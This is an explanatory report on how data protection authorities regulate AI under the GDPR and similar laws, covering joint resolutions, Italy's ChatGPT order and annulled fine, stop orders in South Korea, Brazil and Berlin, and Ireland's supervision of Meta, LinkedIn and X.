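# Privacy regulators acting as AI regulators: who they are and what they have done

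## Why do privacy regulators have power over AI?

A data protection authority, or privacy regulator, is a public body that enforces the law on personal data. In most countries it works independently of the government. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and France created its authority, the CNIL, in 1978. Since May 2018, European Union countries have all applied the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For most of that time the authorities dealt with government files, marketing lists and leaked customer records. Since 2023 they have also investigated, suspended and fined companies that build AI.

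Privacy regulators' power over AI comes from an existing law, the GDPR, which covers almost any automated "processing" of "personal data". Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, including false statements and information that the person has made public. Processing is almost anything one can do with that data, from copying and storing to combining and erasing. AI developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from public web pages where people write about themselves and each other. Developers process personal data when they copy those pages and when they train a model on them. Any sentence the finished chatbot produces about a real person is also personal data.

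The same definitions limit this power. A privacy regulator has no authority over whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless personal data is involved.

### One forum post

Suppose that in 2019 Marta Weiss wrote, under her own name, on a public forum for migraine patients that she had stopped taking a drug because it made her drowsy at work. Some years later, an AI developer scrapes the forum, using software to copy its pages automatically and in bulk, and trains a chatbot on the copy. An employer considering Weiss for a job asks the chatbot about her, and it answers that she lost her last job over drug use.

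The developer needed a legal basis before it copied anything. The GDPR offers six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Weiss never consented and has no contract with the developer, so it will rely on legitimate interests. That basis allows use without consent if the interest is lawful, the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh the interest. Europe's authorities have had to work out afresh how this test applies to AI training. Weiss's post was public, and she expected other migraine patients to read it. The Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators, took the position in its *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025) that public availability does not by itself supply a lawful basis, and that one has to ask what the person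 could reasonably have expected.

Weiss's post is also about her health. Information about health, like information about religion, politics, sexuality and similar matters, is special category data, which companies may not use without a further exception. The most likely exception here is that Weiss clearly made the information public herself. That exception would not cover a post by her sister about the same migraines.

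The next requirement is transparency. A company that obtains someone's data from another source normally has a month to tell that person who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it got it. A developer with billions of pages will say that writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort. The GDPR allows an exception on that ground, but the developer must then publish the information instead. The Global Privacy Assembly says such a notice should cover the categories of data, the sources, how long the developer keeps the data and who else receives it. Even a complete notice helps Weiss only if she thinks to read the website of a company she has never dealt with.

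The duty of accuracy applies to the chatbot's answer. A language model generates a probable sequence of words rather than looking up a record, so it can combine a drug, a job and a name into a false story even if its training data contains no false statements. In their resolution, the authorities asked developers to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, including using good datasets and testing the model's output, and suggested disclaimers for some high-risk uses. A disclaimer may make the employer more careful, but it doesn't correct the false statement.

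Finally, Weiss has the right to ask the company what data it holds about her, to demand that it correct or delete the data, and to object to its use. The company ordinarily has a month to respond. Legislators wrote these rights with databases in mind, where a company can find a record and delete it. The AI company can remove her post from the training set and block answers that mention her name, but neither step reverses the post's effect on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The only dependable way to do that is to retrain the model without the post.

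### What an authority can do about it

If Weiss complains, the authority can open an inquiry, demand documents and answers, and enter the company's premises. It can order the company to correct or erase data, change its practices, or stop using data in a certain way, temporarily or permanently. For a chatbot, an order to stop using data may mean switching the service off in that country. In urgent cases, the authority can issue that order before its investigation ends.

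Privacy regulators can also fine companies. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for breaching the basic principles, which include legal basis and accuracy, is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €2 billion, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million up to €20 million. The maximum for lesser breaches is half as much. Companies can appeal to a court, as OpenAI did in Rome against its Italian fine.

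Which authority gets the case is a separate matter. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule a company that works across the EU answers mainly to one of them. If Weiss lives in Vienna and the developer has its European headquarters in Dublin, her complaint travels like this:

1. The company's main establishment in the EU determines the lead authority. This is normally its central office there, or the office that decides how it uses data. Many large technology firms have theirs in Dublin, which puts Ireland's Data Protection Commission in charge.
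2. Weiss complains to the Austrian authority. It hands the matter to Dublin but keeps a say as an authority "concerned".
3. The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
4. They have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If none of them does, the draft binds them all.
5. If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit together. The Board settles it, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the Irish authority must issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

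Other EU privacy regulators can act without going through the Irish regulator in two cases. In an emergency, any authority may impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. And a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so it answers to the regulators in every member state. OpenAI was in this position when Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023.

The arrangement gives Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) an unusual amount of influence over AI. On 4 December 2026, the DPC disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents* that it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and the training of related models. It held these talks as lead authority, and so on behalf of people far beyond Ireland.

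### Commissioners and boards

News reports often credit an authority's decision to its head. This is accurate where the law gives the authority's powers to a single commissioner, as it does in Canada, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) lists who signed for each of its 61 authorities, and these three each have one signatory, Philippe Dufresne for Canada, Michael Webster for New Zealand and Ada Chung Lai-Ling for Hong Kong.

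Other authorities are boards. Pasquale Stanzione (the president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni (the vice-president) and Agostino Ghiglia (a board member) signed for Italy. Stanzione has one vote, which is decisive only in a tie. Ireland has three commissioners, Des Hogan (the chair), Dale Sunderland and Niamh Sweeney. In France, Marie-Laure Denis presides over the CNIL's 18 members, but a separate committee, on which she does not sit, imposes the fines. South Korea's Song Kyung-hee chairs a commission of nine.

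It is sensible to credit a board's decisions to the board, and to credit its head with what the head personally did or argued. There are exceptions. In Italy, for example, the president can act alone when the board cannot meet in time, but the order lapses unless the board confirms it within weeks. A signature doesn't always show who was behind a statement either. Deputies signed the imagery statement for Germany's federal authority and the Dutch authority, and an executive director, William Malcolm, signed it for Britain.

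### The claim that the law already covers AI

Legislatures have been slow to write AI laws. In the meantime, privacy authorities have maintained in a series of joint texts that existing privacy law applies to AI. Most of these texts come from two forums, the Global Privacy Assembly and a roundtable of the G7 countries' authorities and their EU counterparts. The CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) traces the Assembly to 1979, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) puts its membership at over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries. The roundtable dates from 2021, according to Digital Watch's *French CNIL hosts global privacy talks in Paris*.

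None of the joint texts is binding, so an authority that wants to act against a company must still prove that the company broke the authority's own national law.

The early texts deal more with ethics than with enforcement. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* first mentions AI by name in 2018, when members meeting in Brussels issued a Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence. They wanted developers to explain the purpose and effects of their systems well enough for humans to keep overall control. In a 2020 resolution on accountability, they urged organisations to name a human who could hear people's concerns about an automated decision and start a review of it.

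ChatGPT led privacy regulators to change their tone on AI. In June 2023, less than three months after Italy's order against the chatbot, the G7 privacy authorities met in Tokyo and declared that current privacy laws apply to generative AI, even while countries work on AI-specific laws. That October the Global Privacy Assembly adopted a resolution on generative AI, in which its members committed to enforcing the law against it. They also adopted a resolution on AI in employment that backed meaningful human review of employers' AI-assisted decisions.

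Two other statements addressed the companies whose sites are scraped. In August 2023 a dozen authorities, including those of Britain, Canada and Australia, told social media companies that they have a duty to protect the personal data on their sites from unlawful scrapers. On that view, the migraine forum also had a duty to protect Weiss's data. A somewhat larger group followed up in October 2024, after talks with the industry, and added that a platform that trains AI on its own users' posts must also obey privacy law. These statements come closest to having a documented effect on companies. Several platforms replied that they already used many of the recommended protections, but that is their own account, and it does not show that any of them did something new in response.

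Privacy regulators have also argued for a role in future AI laws. The EDPS's *International Conferences*, a record kept by the European Data Protection Supervisor (the authority for the EU's own institutions), lists two AI statements from the G7 authorities' meeting in Rome in October 2024, one about children and the other arguing for the authorities' own role in "fostering trustworthy AI". In February 2025, around the Paris AI summit, the authorities of France, Ireland, Britain, South Korea and Australia signed a joint declaration on data governance for AI, which others joined later that year. It was friendlier to industry than most of the regulators' joint statements, because the signatories promised to clarify which legal bases developers can use and to reduce legal uncertainty. The G7 authorities' statement from Ottawa in June 2025 also addressed responsible innovation, together with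 the protection of children.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is one privacy regulator with a formal AI role. Under the EU's AI Act, it is the market surveillance authority for EU institutions and bodies, and it now describes itself as the EU's independent "data protection and AI authority".

#### The two resolutions of September 2025

The fullest version of the claim is the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution on training data, which its members adopted in Seoul on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly Resolution on collection, use and disclosure of personal data*. Australia's authority proposed it, and 15 other authorities co-sponsored it, including those of Italy, France, Ireland and Canada. Its first operative point is that existing privacy law covers training a model on personal data and that everyone who does this must comply.

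The preamble lists eight principles for developers to follow, including those that governed Weiss's forum post. Under these principles, developers should consider whether they could train the model without any personal data, and they should have safeguards that detect attempts to extract personal data from a finished model. The members also objected to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) when it passes on personal data without a legal basis. They promised to coordinate enforcement, but acknowledged in the same document that their resources are limited compared with those of the companies they police.

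Canada's authority and 13 co-sponsors put forward the second Seoul resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Some privacy laws give people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, and the resolution addresses companies that try to avoid these laws by having an employee click "approve". If Weiss's prospective employer had used an AI system to sift applicants, the members would ask whether the person checking the results had the authority to overrule the system, the expertise to spot a mistake and enough time to look. They would want the employer to judge that person on diligence rather than outcomes, and they suggested testing the process by inserting decisions known to be wrong. They also acknowledged that human oversight cannot rescue a badly designed system, and that sampling may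 have to do where decisions are too fast or too numerous for anyone to check each one.

The United States Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency that also handles privacy, abstained on both. The published texts give no reason. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, no other abstention appears in the public documents.

#### 2026: fake images, agents and schools

The imagery statement of February 2026 was a response to events. It came weeks after the scandal over sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, although the signatories named no company. In the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* they set out four expectations of organisations that develop or use such systems:

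- robust safeguards against misuse, intimate images without consent above all
- honest information about what the system can do and what happens to people who abuse it
- an accessible way to have harmful content removed, and a rapid response
- extra protection for children

The Federal Trade Commission and Japan's authority did not sign the statement. Neither did the national authorities of Spain and Australia, although the Basque, Catalan and Queensland authorities did. There is no public evidence that the statement changed what any company did, and any influence it had would be hard to separate from that of the formal investigations into Grok.

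The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) used weaker language on deepfakes when they met in Paris in June, saying that they "take note" of the enforcement some authorities had undertaken. On agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision), they listed the systems' autonomy, long supply chains and reduced human intervention as difficulties, and agreed to keep sharing information. The most practical item was a collection of members' public enforcement cases, which Japan's authority is assembling. The United States will preside over the next meeting, in 2027.

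The Assembly returned to Brussels in November 2026 and adopted resolutions on agentic AI, AI in education, privacy-enhancing technologies and money laundering. The education resolution, which the CNIL's *AI and Education* (2026) summarises, sets out eleven principles for schools, public authorities and their suppliers, the first of which is that the child's best interests come before other considerations. One of its six commitments is to press for a legal framework for AI in schools. That commitment is compatible with the claim that existing law already covers AI only if "covers" means that the existing rules apply, whether or not they are enough.

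Authorities seem to benefit from the Global Privacy Assembly mostly through the contacts they make there. In Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026), Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, cited early insight into emerging risks and stronger relationships with other authorities, which matter more to a small office than to a large one. Bang (2026) reported in *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘* that Song Kyung-hee, one of the Assembly's seven executive committee members, planned to hold separate talks that week with the Irish, Dutch, Japanese and Brazilian authorities and to meet privacy staff from Google and Meta. Shared positions can also make joint investigations easier, such as the one Canada's federal and provincial commissioners conducted into OpenAI.

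#### Does the old law fit?

Few people now dispute that privacy law applies to AI, but they disagree about how well it works there, and AI agents have sharpened that disagreement. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), argues that agents upset three assumptions of privacy law: that people consent to a known use, that a company can state in advance why it collects data, and that personal data can be distinguished from other data. An agent with an open-ended goal works out its own steps, so nobody can tell the user beforehand what it will do with her emails. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital affairs, came to a similar view in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note prepared with the CNIL, France's privacy regulator. It warned that agentic systems raise questions about how to apply the legal framework at all, and that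 they weaken users' control over where their data goes. The CNIL's involvement gives the note some weight, since regulators have an obvious interest in believing that their own law is adequate.

Min takes the opposite view in *The ADM moment* (2026), expecting privacy law, more than any AI statute, to govern agents. Min bases this on rules about automated decisions that will soon take effect. From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to disclose in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information in decisions that significantly affect people. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that automate significant decisions to give notice beforehand, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and explain the outcome. These are privacy rules, which supports Min's prediction, but lawmakers and regulators would hardly have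 written new ones if the general principles had been enough.

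## What happens when a regulator orders an AI service to stop?

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Its developer, OpenAI, confirmed that users could also have seen strangers' names and email addresses, and the expiry dates and last four digits of subscribers' credit cards. Within two weeks ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. OpenAI's dispute with the Italian privacy regulator lasted three years and ended when a court annulled the regulator's fine. By then OpenAI had long since made many of the changes the regulator wanted.

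### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative. The Garante soon had concerns beyond the bug. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that concluded the case, OpenAI appeared to have no legal basis for training its models on personal data, and had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. ChatGPT also produced false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI meant it for people above that age.

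On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used his emergency power to act without the board and temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. In practice OpenAI could comply only by blocking access from Italy, which it did.

On 11 April the board offered to lift the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned the same day. The company had:

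- published a notice explaining how it uses personal data for training, with a link that people would see before they registered
- created a form with which people in Europe could object to the use of their data or ask OpenAI to delete it
- chosen legitimate interests as its legal basis for training, after the Garante ruled out relying on a contract
- let users opt out of having their conversations used for training
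- begun asking new users for their date of birth, refusing those under 13 and requiring those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed

Some of these changes were weaker than they sound. Anyone could type a false date of birth. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, and meanwhile it took requests by email or through the form. It did not choose a company to do proper age checks until September 2023. That company, Yoti, would inspect an identity document or estimate the user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

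The ninth condition caused the most trouble. The Garante wanted a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data and how they could have it deleted. It wanted OpenAI to agree the content with it beforehand. In May 2023 OpenAI reported that it had met this condition through a newspaper interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, advertisements in two papers and a page on its website. It had cleared none of this with the Garante, which objected strongly and later refused to lend its logo to a revised campaign.

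### The fine and its annulment

The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November in decision 755. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to the regulator, identified a legal basis before it began training, or carried out the campaign as ordered. It also found that OpenAI had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks. It told OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Garante had never used this power before.

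OpenAI's own paperwork gives some support to the charge about legal basis. The first draft of its data protection impact assessment dates from 24 February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch. The Cross-Border Data Forum article calls the Garante's findings difficult to contest but questions the size of the fine. The fine was close to Clearview AI's €20 million fine for building a facial recognition database from scraped photographs, which looks like the more serious offence.

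OpenAI appealed to the Court of Rome. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the entire decision.

The court based its decision on timing. When the Garante began, OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's single EU establishment and became its lead authority. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante had begun lawfully but should then have handed the file to the Irish regulator.

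The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company sets up in the EU during a case. The court relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board concluded that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The opinion is not binding law, but the court treated it as authoritative guidance.

The Garante had tried to split the case by sending Ireland the file on breaches it considered still under way and keeping those it considered finished before OpenAI gained a lead authority in February 2024. It pointed out that the Board had said its opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing breaches. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that the Garante's theory would require a judge to examine the merits of a case before knowing whether the regulator was entitled to bring it. The court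 added that other countries' authorities had sent their own OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court therefore left OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal undecided, including whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, whether it should have reported the leak to the Garante, and whether the €15 million fine was too high. It did not review the March 2023 emergency order either, because OpenAI had asked it to annul only the later decision. It even listed urgent measures among the exceptions that allow a national authority to act despite the one-stop-shop.

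### Can a company escape by setting up in Ireland?

*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the judgment may have put a whole period of conduct beyond any regulator's reach. The court explained why the Garante lost the case, but not how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. The clearest example is the unreported leak. The 72-hour deadline for notifying a regulator passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary.

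The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), is less worried about this. It expects Ireland to take up the alleged breaches, so that the file merely "changes hands". That is plausible for anything OpenAI was still doing in February 2024. For breaches that ended earlier, the Board's opinion suggests that Ireland inherits the whole case, but this is untested. The judge gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction between finished and continuing breaches, so Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that the court erased it without examining it.

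Their best example is DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. A dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country and had it recognised a month before the first fine, every other authority would have to stop. A company that does this also acquires a permanent regulator in Europe, which is a disadvantage, but it can choose the country and, to some extent, the date.

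A single judge at first instance made the ruling, and Christakis and Monga think the question may belong before the EU's Court of Justice. The Garante said in March 2026 that it could not assess an appeal until it had the court's reasons, which came out on 28 May. In early June, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court. There is no public report that it has.

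### Replika, DeepSeek and fake nudes

The Garante issued its first stop order against a chatbot on 2 February 2023, before its order against ChatGPT. It barred Luka, the American company behind the "virtual friend" Replika, from processing the data of people in Italy. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile users because the app had no age checks and could give sexual replies. The Garante suspended the order that June, subject to conditions, and in April 2025 fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis, an adequate privacy notice and age verification. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains the model behind Replika.

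Replika was also fined under the GDPR and generates its replies with a language model, so the OpenAI fine was not the only one on generative AI. Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, correctly calls the OpenAI fine the first on a generative AI developer. Christakis and Monga call it the only one on a generative AI "launch", which is defensible because Replika had been on the market since 2017. The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum article, "One Fine, Zero Survivors", is wrong unless it refers only to ChatGPT's launch period. The Replika fine appears to stand, as there is no public report of a court reversing it. The argument that won OpenAI's case would not help Luka now, even if it set up in Dublin, because the Garante has already reached its final decision.

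After DeepSeek's app became very popular in January 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they kept it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, although people who had installed it could reportedly still use it. The order was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Ireland's and France's authorities also questioned DeepSeek in early 2025, and the Dutch authority warned the public about it, but none of them blocked it.

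The Garante has also acted against lesser-known companies. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) describes an order against the British Virgin Islands company that runs Clothoff, an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Garante Privacy's *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2025) is a formal warning, issued in December 2025, to people who use such tools to manipulate real voices and images. It names Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, and states that making deepfakes without consent can break privacy law and may be a crime. That year the Garante also suspended facial recognition at Milan's Linate airport because the system kept the biometric data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive. Another case concerned a plug-in that estimates workers' stress from their chat messages.

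### The board behind the orders

Parliament elected the Garante's four-member board in July 2020, more than a year late (Becchi 2026, *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*). The members were Stanzione, a law professor; Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, who presented the OpenAI case to the board as rapporteur; Agostino Ghiglia; and Guido Scorza.

Scorza, a technology lawyer who often explained the Garante's AI cases in interviews and online, was the member best known abroad. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*, he resigned in January 2026 while Rome prosecutors were investigating all four members over alleged embezzlement and corruption, an inquiry that followed television reports. In *#cosedaexgarante*, Scorza denied any responsibility, called both the journalists' and the prosecutors' inquiries legitimate, and said he was leaving because the authority needed to regain the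 public's trust.

On 2 July 2026 Stanzione told parliament that filling the seat was urgent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. No election has been reported since, so the board still seems to have three members in December 2026. They can still make decisions, and the whole board's seven-year term ends in 2027 anyway.

### Stop orders in South Korea, Brazil and Berlin

Regulators elsewhere have tried gentler and harsher versions of the same thing. Of the three cases below, only Brazil's was a binding order.

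| | South Korea and DeepSeek | Brazil and Meta | Berlin and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unclear data transfers by a popular new app | A new privacy policy allowing AI training on users' posts | Transfers of users' data to China |
| Legal tool | A recommendation to suspend downloads | A preventive order, with a daily fine for disobeying it | A notice of illegal content to Apple and Google |
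| Length | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | 2 July to 30 August 2024 | No fixed period; notice of 27 June 2025 |
| Company response | DeepSeek agreed and changed its practices | Meta withdrew AI features, then negotiated | DeepSeek had refused to withdraw the app; Google said it would review the notice |
| Outcome | Downloads resumed | Training could resume, on conditions | No known delisting |

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, then chaired by the law professor Ko Hak-soo, asked DeepSeek to suspend new downloads while it fixed its privacy problems. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek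 stopped sending the prompts, gave users a way to opt out of training and published a Korean privacy policy. The commission also recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts destroyed.

The commission had dealt with OpenAI two years earlier, over the same bug that started the Italian case. In July 2023 it imposed a penalty of 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, because OpenAI had not reported the leak within 24 hours. The leak affected 687 users in South Korea. Since then the commission has put more effort into guidance. In March 2024 it published a review of the main language model services, including OpenAI's, Google's and Naver's, and recommended better protection for personal data in training sets. It issued guidelines on the use of public data for AI in July 2024 and on generative AI in August 2025. Song Kyung-hee, a former science ministry official who had worked on AI policy,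 succeeded Ko in October 2025.

Brazil's National Data Protection Authority, then headed by Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, moved faster against Meta than the Garante had against OpenAI. Meta's new policy took effect on 26 June 2024, and six days later the authority suspended the use of personal data for AI training, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. It doubted that legitimate interests covered the training, found that Meta had explained the change badly and made it hard to object, and was concerned about children's data. Meta called the order a setback for innovation and switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the suspension and let Meta train its models on Brazilian adults' posts after the company agreed to notify users in its apps and by email, simplify the objection form and exclude data from the accounts of under-18s.

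Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, had a harder problem, because a fine is of little use against a company in China with no European office. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app from German stores. It did neither. She then reported the app to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to assess any notice of illegal content but lets them disagree with it. The main weakness of this method is that the decision rests with Apple and Google, and neither is known to have removed the app in response.

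### Are fast orders a good idea?

The main argument for these orders is speed. OpenAI made its first changes within a month of the order, and Meta and DeepSeek made theirs within about ten weeks. The Garante's fine took 19 months and then failed in court. The Cross-Border Data Forum article, although scathing about Europe's enforcement record, credits the 2023 order with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. It also argues that pressure from regulators helped persuade OpenAI to establish itself in Europe. If so, the 2023 order contributed to the Garante's later loss in court.

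An order to stop mostly hurts users. Italians who relied on ChatGPT for work lost it overnight, including those who had paid for it. Many soon regained access, and the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the order increased Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks. In their study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, losing ChatGPT slowed experienced programmers on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work. An order that people can bypass with a VPN (software that hides a user's location) does little to protect them individually, but it can still put pressure on the company, which wants its ordinary customers back.

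A court may also reverse an order after the harm is done, since a regulator that acts first has not yet proved its case. No court has so far reversed any of the stop orders described here. The Rome judgment suggests that stop orders are legally safer than fines, since the court recognised the exception for emergencies. But that exception has a three-month limit, so a company with an Irish office and good lawyers may prefer to wait. Another drawback of speed is that a negotiated settlement sets no precedent. There is still no ruling from the Rome proceedings on whether OpenAI was allowed to train ChatGPT on Italians' data.

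DeepSeek responded differently to Italy and South Korea, which suggests that an order's success depends heavily on whether the company wants to stay in the country. It told the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, that European law did not apply to it, and Italy ended up with a partial block and no known changes to the service. In South Korea, it appointed a local representative and admitted neglecting the country's privacy law. The Korean request was also easier to accept, because DeepSeek kept its existing users while it negotiated.

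## Who decides in the EU whether AI may be trained on personal data?

For most large developers, the decision falls first to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead authority for companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. The DPC applies criteria that the EU's privacy regulators agreed in December 2024, and courts can overrule it. So far it has mostly negotiated, persuading companies to delay, narrow or drop plans for AI training. It has not formally approved any of those plans.

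### How Ireland's regulator works

A single commissioner, Helen Dixon, ran the DPC until February 2024. Des Hogan, a government lawyer, and Dale Sunderland, one of Dixon's deputies, then took over, and Niamh Sweeney joined them in October 2025. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of about €29 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish state provides the budget and receives any fines the DPC imposes.

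The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its AI work through what it calls supervision, which is separate from complaints and formal inquiries. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's review of five years of this work, describes supervision as a voluntary process for influencing a product before the company starts using people's data. A company tells the DPC what it plans to launch and hands over its risk assessments. Officials ask questions, consult other European authorities where necessary, and send recommendations. The company revises its plan, launches, and sometimes has to report back later. If the DPC is still dissatisfied, it can open an inquiry or ask the High Court for an urgent order.

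The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way between 2021 and 2025. When it published the review in September, it said that most of these engagements ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the supervisors' decisions involved transparency. Some companies had a reason not to tell people about their systems, since a fraud detector works less well once fraudsters know about it. The DPC replied that explaining a system afterwards does not excuse a company from telling people beforehand. By May 2026, AI made up a quarter of the DPC's contact with companies, and generative AI made up 79% of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

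Discussions with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) can lead to modest changes. In February 2025 OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flights or book a table for a user, and later showed officials how its safeguards worked. The DPC asked for clearer information. OpenAI revised a help page, linked to it from the introductory screens, and added a warning that users should monitor the agent. It launched the agent in the EU that July.

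In March 2025, LinkedIn told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it would start training its own generative models on members' data in November. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and the period it would draw them from. It also improved its measures for excluding under-18s and added filters for pages and groups where people share sensitive information, such as trade union content. The DPC decided it did not need to intervene further for the time being, but required LinkedIn to report on the safeguards within five months of starting the training.

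### Meta's pause and restart

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June it paused the plan at the DPC's request. Meta was also under pressure from the Austrian campaign group noyb, which had just filed complaints against it in eleven countries.

That September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, so that every authority would use the same criteria. The Board answered in December. Meta returned with new paperwork in February 2025 and set 27 May as the date on which training would begin. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta had changed by then. It had:

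- notified all users, in both 2024 and 2025
- simplified the objection form, made it work inside the apps and kept it available for over a year
- given users more notice and told them how to make all their old posts private
- improved its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's output

Meta did not have to ask for consent. The Ísland.is notice *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence* told Icelandic users that Meta would treat silence as approval, so anyone who disagreed had to object by the end of May. Euronews (2025) reported that the Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities had warned users about Meta's plans in April. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, considered an emergency measure against Meta but decided not to take it, for the sake of a common European approach.

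The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has not ruled on whether Meta's AI training is lawful. It told Meta to evaluate its own safeguards, and in May 2025 it expected the evaluation that October. In its annual report, the DPC instead said the evaluation was due whenever Meta completes a training run with European data.

### X and Grok

The DPC was tougher on X. PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training* reports that X began training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts on 7 May 2024 but did not offer an opt-out until 16 July. In August the DPC asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X. The DPC had never used this power before, and no other lead authority had taken such a step, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, and the court struck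 out the case on 4 September after X made that commitment permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) shows that X's promise covers only data from 7 May to 1 August 2024. The Decoder's *Irish data protection authority investigates Grok again* therefore overstates the promise by calling it a commitment to stop training on public posts for good. The case did not settle whether X had broken the law.

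The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened an inquiry in April 2025 into whether X lawfully used public posts to train Grok. By the end of the year, X had answered several rounds of questions and the DPC was still gathering information.

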